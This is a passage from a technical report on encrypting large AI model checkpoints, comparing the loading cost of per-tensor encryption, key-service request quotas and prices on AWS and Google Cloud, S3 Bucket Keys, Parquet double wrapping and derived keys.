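| Model | Tensors | Save, plain | Save, encrypted | Load in PyTorch, plain | Load in PyTorch, encrypted | Load in NumPy, plain | Load in NumPy, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 311 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
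| 1.7B | 311 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 0.09 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 4B | 398 | 11.5 | 18.3 | 0.16 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 8B | 399 | 24.2 | 37.7 | 0.40 | 24.7 | 10.5 | 24.4 |
| 14B | 443 | 36.3 | 70.2 | 0.77 | 43.4 | 18.8 | 42.7 |
| 32B | 707 | 76.9 | 150.4 | 1.6 | 95.3 | 41.4 | 95.0 |

Saving the largest model took almost twice as long with encryption. The paper gives an average increase of 62% for PyTorch, but that figure combines saving to disk and to memory. For disk alone, the average is about 73%.

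How much encryption slows loading depends on the framework. With encryption, the 32B model took 61 times as long to load in PyTorch but only 2.3 times as long in NumPy. The encrypted load times were almost identical, so the ratios differ because PyTorch loads the unencrypted file much faster. PyTorch can use the weights of an ordinary safetensors file where the operating system has placed them in memory, whereas the NumPy version copies each tensor. Peak memory use fits this explanation. Without encryption, loading the 32B model, which takes up about 65 GB, peaked at 65 GB in PyTorch and 129 GB in NumPy. With encryption, both peaked at about 195 GB, enough for three copies of the model.

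The benchmark summed the numbers in each tensor to make sure the weights were really in memory, yet PyTorch processed 65 GB in 1.6 seconds. A hard disk, which typically reads about 0.25 GB per second, would have needed more than four minutes. The operating system must already have had the files in memory, so the loading tests leave out the time to fetch weights from storage. A loader could hide some of the delay by fetching one tensor while decrypting another. But the encrypted version handled only about 0.7 GB per second, so it would still limit loading speed on faster storage.

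The researchers also loaded the models into two programs for running them. Encryption raised the 32B model's loading time from 21 to 108 seconds in Hugging Face's Transformers library, and from 7.6 to 112 seconds in vLLM, which developers use to serve models to many users at once. The paper reports an average slowdown of about 8 times in vLLM, but the loading times it lists imply slowdowns of 6 to 20 times, with an average of 13. Once the model was in memory, encryption made almost no difference to its speed. In vLLM, the 32B model generated 42.9 tokens (word fragments) per second after an encrypted load and 43.1 after an ordinary one.

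### Where does the extra time go?

The researchers broke down the time for a single tensor of about 300 MiB:

| Step when loading in PyTorch | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the encrypted data | 0.185 | 45.2% |
| Decrypting it | 0.055 | 13.5% |
| Converting the result to a Python object | 0.168 | 41.1% |
| Total | 0.410 | 100% |

NumPy's figures were nearly the same. Saving was similar. Encryption added 0.21 seconds for this tensor, of which copying took 0.17 seconds and the encryption itself 0.05.

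These figures imply that the library decrypted about 5.6 GB per second, which is normal for this cipher. LMCache (2026), a system that stores intermediate results from running models, estimates 4 to 8 GB per second per processor core for the version with 128-bit keys. At 5.6 GB per second, decrypting the 32B model would take about 12 of the 95 seconds. Decrypting the example's 2 TB checkpoint would take one core about six minutes, or 64 cores about six seconds if they shared the work perfectly. It would take this long with any number of keys, because the cipher has to process the same 2 TB.

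Better software could remove much of the rest. According to the library documentation, programs running Python 3.11 or later can now use decrypted data without an extra copy. If this eliminated the whole conversion step and changed nothing else, the 300 MiB tensor would load in about 0.24 seconds instead of 0.41. The documentation gives no new timings, so the actual improvement is unknown.

The newer version of the format also encrypts each tensor in chunks of 2 MiB by default. The format in the paper has one tag for the whole tensor, so a machine that needs an eighth of a matrix has to decrypt all of it to check that nobody has altered the data. With chunks, the machine could decrypt only the parts it needs. Chunks would help most with a block of neighbouring rows, which are stored together. For a block of columns, the machine would probably have to decrypt nearly every chunk, because the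 columns are spread across the whole matrix.

### How much of the cost comes from the number of keys?

The tests don't directly measure how much a key for every tensor slows things down, because every encrypted run used one key per tensor and there is no encrypted baseline with one key per file. The slowdowns in the table combine the effects of encryption, the library's copying and having many keys. Isolating the effect of many keys would require running the same library on the same files with one key and then with hundreds.

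The existing results suggest that keys account for little of the loading time that encryption adds. The 4B and 8B models have almost the same number of tensors, 398 and 399, and therefore almost the same number of keys, but the 8B model is about twice as large. In PyTorch, encryption added 12.1 seconds to the loading time of the 4B model and 24.3 seconds to that of the 8B model, so the extra time roughly doubled with the amount of data. Two models are too few to estimate how much time each key adds.

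The library also took only 0.3 milliseconds to parse the header of a 3.72 GB model with 81 tensors. If the time grew in proportion to the number of tensors, parsing a header for 50,000 would take about 0.2 seconds. The paper doesn't specify whether the measurement includes unwrapping the data keys, but each unwrapping involves only 32 bytes.

These results are less certain to hold for models with many small tensors. The largest model in the tests has 707 tensors, averaging 93 MB each, whereas the example has 50,000 and some published mixture-of-experts models may have more than 200,000. None of the six models tested is a mixture of experts. Overhead too small to notice with 707 keys, such as the time to look up each record, could matter with several hundred times as many. The tests also either used local master keys or didn't report how long a broker took to supply one, so they don't show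 how long it would take to contact a key service separately for each tensor.

### How much space do the key records need?

Each encrypted tensor added about 0.25 KB to the file. For the 32B model, the total was 178 KB for 707 tensors, or about 0.0003% of the model's size. The data key, two nonces and two tags take up 88 bytes, which become 124 characters when stored as text in the header. The tensor's name, the field labels and the punctuation make up the rest of the 0.25 KB.

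If every data key needs a record of this size, the example requires the following amounts of storage:

| One data key for each | Key records for one checkpoint | Key records for 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 0.25 KB | 0.25 MB |
| Shard | 125 KB | 125 MB |
| File | 0.5 MB | 0.5 GB |
| Tensor | 12.5 MB | 12.5 GB |
| Slice, if each tensor has 500 | 6.25 GB | 6.25 TB |

Tensor keys therefore add 12.5 GB to an archive of 2,000 TB, or 37.5 GB with copies in three regions. Even a key for each of the 25 million slices in a checkpoint would add only about 0.3%. Very small tensors grow by a larger proportion, but they make up a tiny part of a model. For example, a 0.25 KB record adds about 8% to the 3,072-byte GPT-2 tensor described earlier.

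Encrypting in chunks makes the records larger, because each chunk needs its own 16-byte tag. The library derives the chunks' nonces from one starting value, so it doesn't store them separately. A 40 MB tensor has 20 chunks of up to 2 MiB, so its record would grow from 0.25 KB to roughly 0.65 KB, and the total for a checkpoint would grow from 12.5 MB to about 33 MB. Most of that increase doesn't depend on the number of keys, since encrypting the same chunks under one key would require just as many tags.

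### How does Tensorizer divide the weights?

Tensorizer, a library for fast model loading from the cloud company CoreWeave, also encrypts weights in small pieces but handles keys much more simply. CoreWeave's *Tensor Encryption* explains that the library splits the weights into chunks of up to 2 MiB and encrypts each one independently with XSalsa20-Poly1305, which, like AES-GCM, produces a tag for detecting changes.

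The user supplies Tensorizer with the key when saving the model and again when loading it, either as random bytes or as a password that the library converts into a key. Tensorizer leaves the user to wrap the key, store it and decide who may have it, and Zhu and colleagues criticise this limited key management. A developer with its own key service may not mind, because it can wrap the Tensorizer key there and needs only one key record for it.

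Tensorizer protects less of the file than CryptoTensors. CoreWeave's *Tensorizer* warns that it doesn't encrypt or authenticate tensor names, shapes and other metadata, or prevent someone from reordering chunks or cutting some off. CryptoTensors also leaves the names and shapes readable, but its signature would reveal a change to them. A developer using Tensorizer for checkpoints would need to sign the whole file separately, or keep a trusted record of its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

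CoreWeave's published speeds don't show how much this encryption slows loading. In its test on OPT-30B, an older model with 30 billion parameters, Tensorizer took a median of 23.2 seconds to load the model, compared with 36.8 for safetensors. CoreWeave's *tensorizer* (2026) reports about 5 GB per second for a 20 GB model over a fast network. CoreWeave doesn't say that encryption was on for either result. It says decryption runs in the background on several processor cores while the model loads, which should reduce the delay, but it gives no measurements of that delay. vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* confirms that vLLM supports encrypted Tensorizer files but doesn't give timings either.

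## How many key-service requests does each choice cause?

A reader has to ask the key service to unwrap every key that the root key wraps directly. For all the readers together, the number of requests is:

requests = K × R × L × (1 − c)

K is the number of keys the service must unwrap for one load, R is the number of readers, L is the number of times each reader loads the checkpoint, and c is the share of those keys that readers already have in a cache. In the example, 100 serving replicas each load the checkpoint once. They have just started, so their caches are empty and c is 0:

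| One data key for each | Requests per replica | Requests for 100 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1 | 100 |
| Shard | 500 | 50,000 |
| File | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Tensor | 50,000 | 5 million |

The last row applies only if the root key wraps each tensor key directly. If the service wraps only the master key of each CryptoTensors file, a replica makes 2,000 requests and still ends up with 50,000 data keys. An intermediate wrapping key for the whole checkpoint would reduce the number of requests to one.

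### How long would the replicas wait?

AWS limits how many requests per second an account can make to its key service, AWS KMS, in each region. According to AWS's *Request quotas*, the default limit for symmetric root keys is 100,000 operations per second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland. It is 20,000 in six other regions, including Frankfurt and Tokyo, and 10,000 everywhere else. Customers can also keep root keys in a custom key store, which uses either a dedicated cluster of security hardware or a system outside AWS. Each custom key store has a limit of 1,800 operations per second.

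Dividing the number of requests by these quotas gives the shortest possible time for 100 replicas to get their keys:

| One data key for each | 100,000 per second | 20,000 per second | 10,000 per second | 1,800 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s |
| Shard | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 5 s | 28 s |
| File | 2 s | 10 s | 20 s | 1 min 51 s |
| Tensor | 50 s | 4 min 10 s | 8 min 20 s | 46 min |

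A replica that fetches weights at 10 GB per second needs 200 seconds to load the 2 TB checkpoint, and it can request keys during that time. File keys would therefore add little or no delay under any of these quotas. Tensor keys would also arrive in time with a quota of 100,000 requests per second, but with a quota of 10,000 the replicas would wait longer for keys than for weights.

The actual wait could be longer. Encrypting, decrypting and generating data keys all count towards the same quota, as do requests from every other program in the account and from AWS services acting for it. KMS rejects requests above the quota, so the replicas have to retry them. A training job saving a checkpoint at the same time may also have its requests rejected.

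A loader can also be slow without reaching any quota. Assuming each reply takes 10 milliseconds, a replica that requests 50,000 keys one after another waits 500 seconds. With 100 requests in progress at a time, it waits 5 seconds.

AWS will raise the ordinary quotas if asked. It also counts each request against the account that makes it, even if another account owns the root key, so a developer could spread its replicas over several accounts and get a separate quota for each. Neither approach helps with a custom key store in AWS's own security hardware, because AWS doesn't raise that store's quota and counts requests from all accounts towards it.

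Many articles give lower quotas than these. AWS doubled the defaults in July 2024, from 50,000 to 100,000 in the three regions with the highest limits (AWS, 2024). The text of the quotas page still mentions 5,500, 10,000 and 50,000 in places, but its table has the current values.

Google Cloud has much lower default quotas, although it doesn't enforce most of them strictly. Since February 2026, as Google Cloud's *Quotas* explains, its key service has measured use in tokens, and one symmetric encryption or decryption costs 100 tokens. The defaults work out as follows:

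| Where the root key is | Default limit | Time for 200,000 requests (file keys) | Time for 5 million requests (tensor keys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 60,000 per minute | 3 min 20 s | 1 h 23 min |
| Security hardware | 30,000 per minute | 6 min 40 s | 2 h 47 min |
| A system outside Google Cloud | 100 per second | 33 min | 13 h 53 min |

The first two limits are soft, so Google Cloud still serves requests above them when it has spare capacity. The limit for external keys is strict. Google Cloud bases an existing project's limits on its past use, and advises new projects that expect heavy use to build up traffic over one to two weeks or request a higher limit in advance. A developer that starts 100 replicas at once should probably request a higher limit, because the sudden demand might exceed the spare capacity. Google Cloud counts requests against the project that holds the keys, so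 spreading the replicas over several projects wouldn't help, unlike on AWS.

### What do the requests cost?

AWS charges $0.03 per 10,000 symmetric requests after the first 20,000 each month. Loading the example's checkpoint on 100 replicas would cost about $15 with tensor keys and about $0.60 with file keys. If every replica restarted once a day, tensor keys would cost about $450 a month and file keys about $18. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* lists the same price per 10,000 operations for three categories of key and $0.15 for a fourth.

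AWS charges $1 a month for each root key and nothing for keeping data keys. In one of its pricing examples, a custom key store with two dedicated hardware units costs $2,380.80 a month, while 2 million decryption requests cost about $6. These amounts are small next to the cost of running 100 replicas of a 2 TB model, so a developer is more likely to reject tensor keys because of the request rate than the price.

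### Does generating keys locally save requests?

A process that saves a checkpoint makes one request to the key service per key, whether it asks for a new data key or generates one itself and sends it to be wrapped. Generating keys locally reduces requests only if the process can also wrap them without the service.

AWS KMS supports root keys for RSA, a cipher that encrypts with a public key and decrypts with a private key. A training process could download the public key once, generate thousands of data keys and wrap them all itself. Replicas would still need the service to unwrap every data key, because the private key never leaves it. They would also face a lower default quota of 1,000 RSA operations per second, so 100 replicas would need at least 83 minutes to unwrap a total of 5 million tensor keys.

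A process can instead use a symmetric wrapping key locally, as Parquet allows, though the key could be stolen from memory. This also reduces requests from readers, since they can unwrap that one key and use it to unwrap the rest.

Without either method, saving the example's checkpoint takes this many requests:

| One data key for each | Data keys | Requests per save | Shortest time at 10,000 per second |
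|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1 | 500 | 0.05 s |
| Shard | 500 | 500 | 0.05 s |
| File | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 s |
| Tensor, if each shard holds whole tensors | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5 s |
| Tensor, if all processes hold a slice of each | 50,000 | 25 million | 42 min |

A single checkpoint key causes as many requests as separate shard keys because all 500 processes need it. One process obtains the new key, and the other 499 each send the service a request to unwrap it. The count in the last row is so high because these 500 requests are repeated for each of the 50,000 tensors. The developer could avoid most of these requests by having one process obtain the keys and send them to the others, but then unwrapped keys would travel over the training network.

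Saving may cause more requests than loading over a whole training run, since many checkpoints are never loaded. With tensor keys and whole tensors in each shard, saving 1,000 checkpoints takes 50 million requests, which cost about $150. The requests take 5 seconds per save and are spread over the whole run, so they are unlikely to delay it much.

### When does a cache help?

A loader needs to cache keys even to achieve the figures in the first table. In the example, a 1 GB file holds about 25 tensors. With file keys, a loader that discards the key after each tensor requests it about 25 times per file. That makes 50,000 requests per replica, as many as with tensor keys. If the loader keeps each key until it has finished with the file, it makes 2,000.

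A cache saves no requests during a single load with tensor keys, because the loader uses each key only once. The cache could keep the keys for a later load, but they would then stay in memory, where an attacker could find them.

A cache can also fail when many threads need the same key at once. AWS's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments* describes this problem at NICE Actimize, which makes software for detecting financial crime. Whenever a cached key expired, each thread that needed it sent its own request. When the threads were encrypting, each one also received a different data key, so the company ended up with nearly one data key for every three database records. Its new cache lets one thread make the request while the others wait, and the company reports that its KMS costs fell by 77%.

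Duplicate requests are a smaller problem with one key per checkpoint. If each replica has 64 loading threads that all request the key at the start, 100 replicas make 6,400 requests instead of 100. At 10,000 requests per second, these take less than a second. A developer who uses file or shard keys has more reason to coordinate the threads, because duplication could multiply a much larger number of requests.

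Replicas could also share a cache. A server in the developer's network could unwrap the 50,000 tensor keys once and pass them to all 100 replicas, which would reduce 5 million requests to 50,000. But that server would have to check each replica's permissions itself, and an attacker who broke into it could take every key. Microsoft describes a similar approach in Azure, where storage and other services make only a few calls to the key service per hour because they cache the results of key requests and periodically check that they still have permission.

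Caching affects writers differently, because reusing a data key means encrypting more data with it. This reduces the number of requests, but a leaked key exposes more data. AWS suggests such reuse to customers who exceed the quota for generating data keys. A developer who gives each tensor its own key and then reuses keys to stay under a quota no longer has a separate key for each tensor.

### How many requests does S3 make by default?

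Many developers leave encryption to their storage service. Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, can encrypt each file (which it calls an object) with its own data key and have KMS wrap that key. According to AWS, S3 makes one KMS request to get the data key when someone uploads an object, and another to unwrap the key when someone downloads the object.

The encryption context is the object's full name, so a key policy can check which object the caller is trying to read. S3 receives the weights unencrypted and handles the data keys itself, whereas in the earlier designs the writer encrypts the weights before storing them. S3 also can't give each tensor in a file a separate key.

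If each of the 100 replicas downloads 2,000 whole files, S3 makes 200,000 requests to KMS, the same number as any other system with one key per file. But loaders often read a file in several parts, and S3 makes a KMS request for each request to an encrypted object. Apache Hadoop's guide *Working with Encrypted S3 Data* warns that a program reading different parts of one file may therefore need the file's key more than once.

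The difference can be large for a safetensors file. A loader that reads the first 8 bytes, then the header, then each of 25 tensors makes 27 requests per file. For 2,000 files and 100 replicas, that is 5.4 million KMS requests, slightly more than with a separate key for every tensor. Yet the checkpoint has only 2,000 data keys, and a leaked key exposes a whole 1 GB file. A developer that uses this type of encryption should count a loader's storage requests as well as its files, or have the loader fetch each file in a single request.

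### How do S3 Bucket Keys reduce the number of requests?

S3 can avoid most of these requests by wrapping data keys under a temporary key of its own, which AWS calls an S3 Bucket Key. A bucket is a named container for objects in S3. AWS's *How Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3) uses Amazon KMS* describes bucket keys as key-encryption keys, or wrapping keys in the terms used here. With the feature on, storage works like this:

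1. A training process uploads its first file to the bucket.
2. S3 asks KMS for a bucket key, which KMS protects with the root key.
3. S3 keeps the bucket key for a limited time and uses it to create a new data key for each object, without contacting KMS again.
4. Once that time is over, S3 gets a new bucket key for the next upload.
5. When a replica downloads a file, S3 uses the bucket key that protects the file's data key. If S3 doesn't already have that bucket key available for the replica, it asks KMS to unwrap it, then reuses it for other files.

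Each object still has its own data key, so a leaked data key exposes only one file. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* claims that the feature can reduce the cost of KMS requests by up to 99%. A 99% reduction in requests would lower the example's 200,000 whole-file requests to 2,000 and its 5.4 million partial-file requests to 54,000.

Customers have reported smaller savings. Mencarelli's *Reducing KMS Costs with S3 Bucket Encryption* describes a company whose reporting tool reread an entire data warehouse every hour and reached its quota of 50,000 requests per second. Bucket keys cut its requests by 92%, from 500 million to 38 million a day, and its daily KMS bill from $1,500 to $300. At the listed price, 38 million requests cost $114, so the bill may have included other charges or the two figures may come from different days. The workload resembles a large group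 of replicas that restarts every hour, because both repeatedly read the same stored objects.

Turning on bucket keys doesn't change objects already in the bucket. The developer has to copy each one, which for the example's archive means 2 million files in each region. AWS's *Reduce encryption costs by using Amazon S3 Bucket Keys on existing objects* describes how Simon Data, a marketing software company, copied only objects that had caused KMS requests in the previous three months. Its monthly KMS spending fell by over 80%. A model developer could copy only the checkpoints it still loads. If the bucket keeps old versions of objects, each copy takes up extra storage until the developer deletes the version it replaced.

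Oracle offers a similar feature in its cloud and recommends it for AI systems that repeatedly load models or checkpoints, but it doesn't publish measurements. The feature is off by default, and Oracle says separate key-service requests for each object provide the greatest isolation between keys.

### What do bucket keys change in policies and logs?

KMS checks its key policy only when it receives a request, and S3 makes no request if it already has the bucket key it needs. Removing a replica's permission to use the root key therefore may not stop its downloads immediately. They may continue until S3 discards the bucket key, and AWS describes the key's lifetime only as limited. S3's own access permissions still apply, so a developer who needs to cut off a replica quickly should change those too.

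With bucket keys, the encryption context also changes from the object's name to the bucket's name. Suppose a key policy lets one group of engineers unwrap keys only for objects whose names begin with `checkpoint-41000/`. That policy would stop working because KMS would no longer receive the object's name. AWS tells customers to rewrite such policies to name the bucket before turning on the feature. If the developer put each checkpoint in its own bucket, a policy could still distinguish between checkpoints, but not between files in the same checkpoint.

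Bucket keys also make the KMS log less useful. By default, the log records a request for each download, with the object's name, but with bucket keys it has far fewer entries and they name only the bucket. After a suspected theft, investigators could see from the log that a caller had obtained a key for the bucket, but they would need S3's access records, if the developer had kept them, to find out which files the caller downloaded.

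Some organisations can't accept less detailed logs. *Lowering S3 KMS Decrypt API Costs in Amazon EMR Spark Jobs*, an article on AWS's community site, re:Post, suggests that customers whose compliance rules exclude bucket keys change how they store and process their data instead. A model's weights, for example, could be packed into fewer files. If the example checkpoint were split into 96 files, like the published copy of Kimi K3, 100 replicas that downloaded whole files would cause 9,600 KMS requests instead of 200,000. Each data key would then cover about 21 GB instead of 1 GB.

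### Why do separate roles reduce the saving?

S3 contacts KMS at least once for each requester that uses a bucket key, so that the log records that requester's access. AWS counts callers as different requesters if they use different accounts or roles, or the same role with different restrictions. A role is a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily.

S3 used to get a new bucket key each time a program took on a role, even if hundreds of programs used the same role. AWS's *Enhance savings for read-heavy workloads with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* explains that programs with the same role and restrictions now share a bucket key. With this change, bucket keys cut KMS requests by as much as 99% in some customers' data-analysis jobs, up from 55%.

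The saving still depends on how the developer assigns roles. If all 500 training processes use one role and save a checkpoint within a few minutes, a handful of bucket keys may protect all 2,000 files. If each process has its own role, S3 needs at least 500 bucket keys. When 100 replicas with separate roles then load the checkpoint, S3 may have to unwrap each of the 500 bucket keys for each replica. That is 50,000 requests, 75% fewer than with whole-file downloads and no bucket keys, but as many as with a separate key for each shard. The developer can avoid most of these requests by giving all the replicas the same role, but the KMS log may then record only the first replica's access.

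## How many levels of wrapping keys are useful?

An S3 Bucket Key sits between the root key and the data keys, and S3 can use it many times without contacting the key service. A developer that encrypts its own checkpoints can add one or more similar levels. But each level puts more keys outside the key service, where they are easier to steal. So a new level is worth adding only if it reduces requests to the key service, controls read access more precisely, or makes a root key easier to replace.

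### What does each level add?

Suppose the developer in the example gives every tensor its own data key. In the simplest arrangement, the root key directly wraps all 50,000 data keys in a checkpoint. The root key never leaves the key service, and only the processes that write or load a tensor hold its data key in readable form. The service can check and log each data key separately, but 100 replicas loading the checkpoint send it 5 million requests.

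The developer could add a wrapping key for each checkpoint. The root key wraps this checkpoint key, and the checkpoint key wraps the 50,000 data keys. Each replica sends the service one request to unwrap the checkpoint key, then unwraps the data keys itself in a fraction of a second, so 100 replicas make only 100 requests. Every replica has the checkpoint key in memory, and an attacker who copies that key can decrypt 2 TB. This adds little risk, because a replica obtains all the data keys anyway. However, the service can only allow or refuse access to the whole checkpoint, and its log no longer records which tensors a reader unwrapped.

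If all 500 processes share a symmetric checkpoint key during training, a compromise of any one of them exposes 2 TB, as with a shared CryptoTensors master key. The developer can again give each process its own wrapping key, or create a public and private key pair for each checkpoint. With a key pair, the training processes would wrap data keys with the public key, and only loaders would receive the private key.

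A group key adds a level between the checkpoint key and the data keys. With one group per layer, each of the 64 group keys would wrap about 780 data keys and protect about 31 GB. This level lets someone read one group without being able to read the others, but only if that person never gets the checkpoint key, and it doesn't reduce the number of requests.

The developer could wrap the group keys directly with the root key, but a full load would then take 64 requests. It could also store two wrapped copies of each group key, one under the root key and one under the checkpoint key. A replica would then need one request to load everything, and a restricted reader would need one for each group it is allowed to read.

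| Arrangement | Requests for 100 full loads | Exposure from one leaked wrapping key outside the service |
|---|---|---|
| Root key wraps data keys | 5 million | No such key |
| Root key wraps checkpoint key, which wraps data keys | 100 | 2 TB |
| Root key wraps group keys, which wrap data keys | 6,400 | 31 GB |
| Root key wraps checkpoint key, which wraps group keys, which wrap data keys | 100 | 2 TB or 31 GB, depending on the key |

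Another level above the checkpoint keys would be hard to justify. One wrapping key for all 1,000 checkpoints would reduce the requests needed to read the entire archive from 1,000 to one, but 1,000 requests are already trivial, and any machine that held the key could decrypt all 2,000 TB. To separate projects, the developer can create a root key for each one and keep those keys inside the service. One level between the root key and the data keys is enough when every reader loads whole models.

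### How does Parquet's double wrapping work?

Parquet, the format for data tables described earlier, has tools that create an intermediate level automatically. Apache Arrow's *Parquet Modular Encryption (Columnar Encryption)*, the guide to a library that reads and writes these files, calls the method double wrapping. A process generates its own wrapping keys and caches them in memory, so it rarely has to contact the key service. The original Java code, to which Anderson contributed in *PARQUET-1373*, works like this:

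1. When a process first encrypts data under a particular root key, it generates a random wrapping key and an identifier for it.
2. It asks the key service to wrap this key, then caches both the readable key and the wrapped copy.
3. It generates a data key for each column of each file and wraps it locally with the cached key.
4. It writes a key record containing the wrapped data key, the wrapped wrapping key and the identifiers of the wrapping key and the root key.
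5. A process that reads the file looks for the wrapping key in its own cache. If the key isn't there, the process asks the service to unwrap the copy in the record.

Double wrapping is on by default in the Java tools and, according to Docs.rs' *Crate parquet_key_management*, in the Rust version, but it isn't part of the file format. Gershinsky's *Encryption key management tools* describes the tools as one of many possible sets and says there is no goal of creating a standard set.

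If the example's training software used this method, each of the 500 processes would create one wrapping key per save. Saving a checkpoint would take 500 requests, and loading it on 100 replicas would take 50,000, the same as with shard keys. The number of data keys would no longer affect the number of requests, so saving would still take 500 even if the software cut every tensor into 500 slices and gave each of the 25 million slices its own key. The processes wouldn't have to share data keys, but the developer would still have to store about 6 GB of key records per checkpoint, and somewhat more if each record repeated the wrapped wrapping key as Parquet's records do.

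### What does a compromised process expose?

A training process that uses double wrapping holds the key to everything it has encrypted since it generated its current wrapping key. In the example, that is 4 GB for one save. The Java tools cache keys for 10 minutes by default, so if the process saves again within that time, the same wrapping key also protects its part of the next checkpoint.

A program that opens one tensor can expose much more data than it reads. Suppose an engineer's program opens a 40 MB tensor. To get the tensor's data key, the program unwraps the wrapping key of the process that wrote the tensor. That wrapping key can also decrypt the other 4 GB or so in the process's shard. If the tensor is cut into 500 slices, each written by a different process, the program needs all 500 wrapping keys. An attacker who copied those keys from the program's memory and had the checkpoint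 files could decrypt the entire 2 TB checkpoint.

A shorter cache lifetime gives an attacker less time to find the keys in memory, but a copied wrapping key will still unwrap the same data keys as long as their old records exist. For its own encryption software, AWS recommends a lifetime long enough to make the cache useful but short enough to limit how long readable keys stay in memory. The example's replicas take about 200 seconds to load a model, so the 10-minute default would cover the whole load.

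However, the keys could remain in a replica's memory for much longer than 10 minutes. The Java code removes expired entries when the process opens another encrypted file, and a replica that loads its model and then serves users for weeks may never open another one. Anderson's code includes a function that clears the caches. A developer using a similar design should call such a function as soon as loading finishes. This wouldn't protect the decrypted weights in memory, but it would prevent a later memory leak from exposing keys to the stored files.

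### How many levels does Google use?

Google uses at least four levels of key to encrypt the data it stores, and usually five or more. Google Cloud (2024) describes the design as it stood in May 2024:

| Key | Where Google uses it in readable form | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | Usually the storage system | One chunk of data, up to several gigabytes |
| Additional wrapping keys, in most storage systems | The storage system | Data keys or other wrapping keys |
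| Service wrapping key | Keystore, Google's internal key service | Keys belonging to one service |
| Keystore master key | Root Keystore, on dedicated machines in each data centre | All the wrapping keys in Keystore |
| Root keystore master key | A distributor, in memory on those same machines | The keys in Root Keystore |

In the basic design, the storage system sends each chunk's wrapped data key to Keystore, which unwraps it. The service wrapping keys never leave Keystore, so they are root keys in the sense used here, even though Google has two more levels of keys above them.

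Google needs the upper levels because it runs the key service itself. Keystore has thousands of copies on ordinary production machines, and the master key protects the wrapping keys stored there. Root Keystore runs on far fewer machines. Nothing wraps the top key, so the distributor keeps it only in memory. A new distributor machine gets the key from one that is running, and each machine regularly compares its keys with those of another machine chosen at random. Google also keeps backups of the key on secure hardware in physical safes in case all the distributor machines in a region restart at once.

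A model developer that rents a key service doesn't have to build anything like this, because the provider protects the root keys. A developer running its own service would have to protect them itself, though it might manage with fewer machines and a simpler design.

The additional keys in Google's storage systems are more relevant to checkpoints. Google Cloud says they reduce delays while keeping the key in Keystore as the root of trust. A checkpoint key has the same effect because the loader contacts the service once and then unwraps the data keys locally. But Google doesn't specify how many levels of these keys each system has or how much data each key covers, so a developer can't tell from its design how many levels they need.

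### Does Google use the same amount of data per key everywhere?

Google varies the amount of data under one key between its services. Google Cloud gives these figures for its default encryption:

| Service | What it stores | Data under one data key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Storage | Files | A chunk, typically 256 KB to 8 MB |
| Spanner and Bigtable | Databases | A chunk, with several in each table |
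| BigQuery | Tables for analysis | A table or part of one |
| Compute Engine disks | Virtual disks | Part of a disk |
| Compute Engine images | Templates for disks | A whole image |
| Pub/Sub | Messages between programs | Messages from a 30-day period, possibly from several customers |

For snapshots, which are backups of virtual disks, Google creates a master key for a group of them and derives keys from it for different ranges of data.

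At these chunk sizes, Google would use between 250,000 and nearly 8 million data keys to encrypt the example's 2 TB checkpoint in Cloud Storage, roughly 5 to 150 times as many as one key per tensor would require. Google can therefore manage far more data keys than a checkpoint needs, but it has its own storage systems and key service. A developer that has to send each key to a rented service under a quota can't assume it could do the same.

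Google's keys stop someone who steals a disk in its data centre from reading the weights. They don't protect against someone who steals the developer's storage credentials, because Google removes its encryption before sending the file, however many keys it used. The developer's own encryption still protects the weights then, unless the thief can also get the developer's keys.

Google doesn't explain why its services differ, but the differences probably follow from how each service writes and reads data. A disk image is written once and used whole, so one key is convenient, while a database constantly changes small parts of a table. A checkpoint used for serving is like a disk image, since most replicas load all of it. During training, it is more like a set of independent files, because hundreds of processes write at the same time.

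### Can a developer derive keys instead of storing them?

Instead of generating random data keys and storing wrapped copies, a developer can calculate each data key from a parent key and the name of the piece it protects. Chen (2022), in *Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions*, sets out the methods approved by NIST, the US standards institute. One of them uses HMAC, a function that mixes a secret key with other data to produce an output that looks random. With the SHA-256 version of HMAC, a single calculation produces a 32-byte key:

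data key = HMAC(parent key, 1 ‖ label ‖ 0 ‖ context ‖ 256)

The symbol ‖ joins the values together. The label gives the key's purpose, such as encrypting weights, and the context identifies the piece, such as a particular tensor in checkpoint 41,000. The number 256 is the key's length in bits. The 1 is a counter, which increases if the developer needs more output than one calculation provides.

Anyone with the parent key and the same inputs can derive the same data key, so the developer doesn't need to store a wrapped copy. In CryptoTensors, this would remove the wrapped key and its nonce and tag from each record, cutting at least 4 GB from the 12.5 GB of records for 1,000 checkpoints. That saving is tiny next to 2,000 TB of weights, but the developer also has no wrapped data keys to lose or attach to the wrong tensor, which is more useful. The developer still needs a record of the nonce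 and tag for the weights.

A leaked data key doesn't help an attacker find the others. Chen requires this of derived keys and calls it key separation. Key separation depends on giving every piece different inputs and encoding them unambiguously. For example, if the software joined the layer and expert numbers without a separator, layer 1, expert 11 and layer 11, expert 1 would both become "111" and get the same key.

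Derived keys can also lead to nonce reuse after a crash. Suppose a training job saves part of checkpoint 41,000, fails, and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. The second attempt may produce slightly different weights, but the names are the same, so the data keys are too. If the software numbers its nonces from zero each time, it will reuse them with the same keys, which breaks AES-GCM's protection. The developer can prevent this by including a random value in the key-derivation context for each attempt, but must then store that value with the checkpoint.

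The main disadvantage of deriving keys is that the developer can't easily replace one that leaks. A random data key is independent of the others, so if it leaks, the developer can generate a new one, re-encrypt the tensor and update its record. A derived key stays the same unless its inputs change, so the developer has to change an input, for example by adding a version number, and record that this tensor now uses version 2. After several such changes, the developer needs a list of exceptions, which loaders must find before they can derive the right keys.

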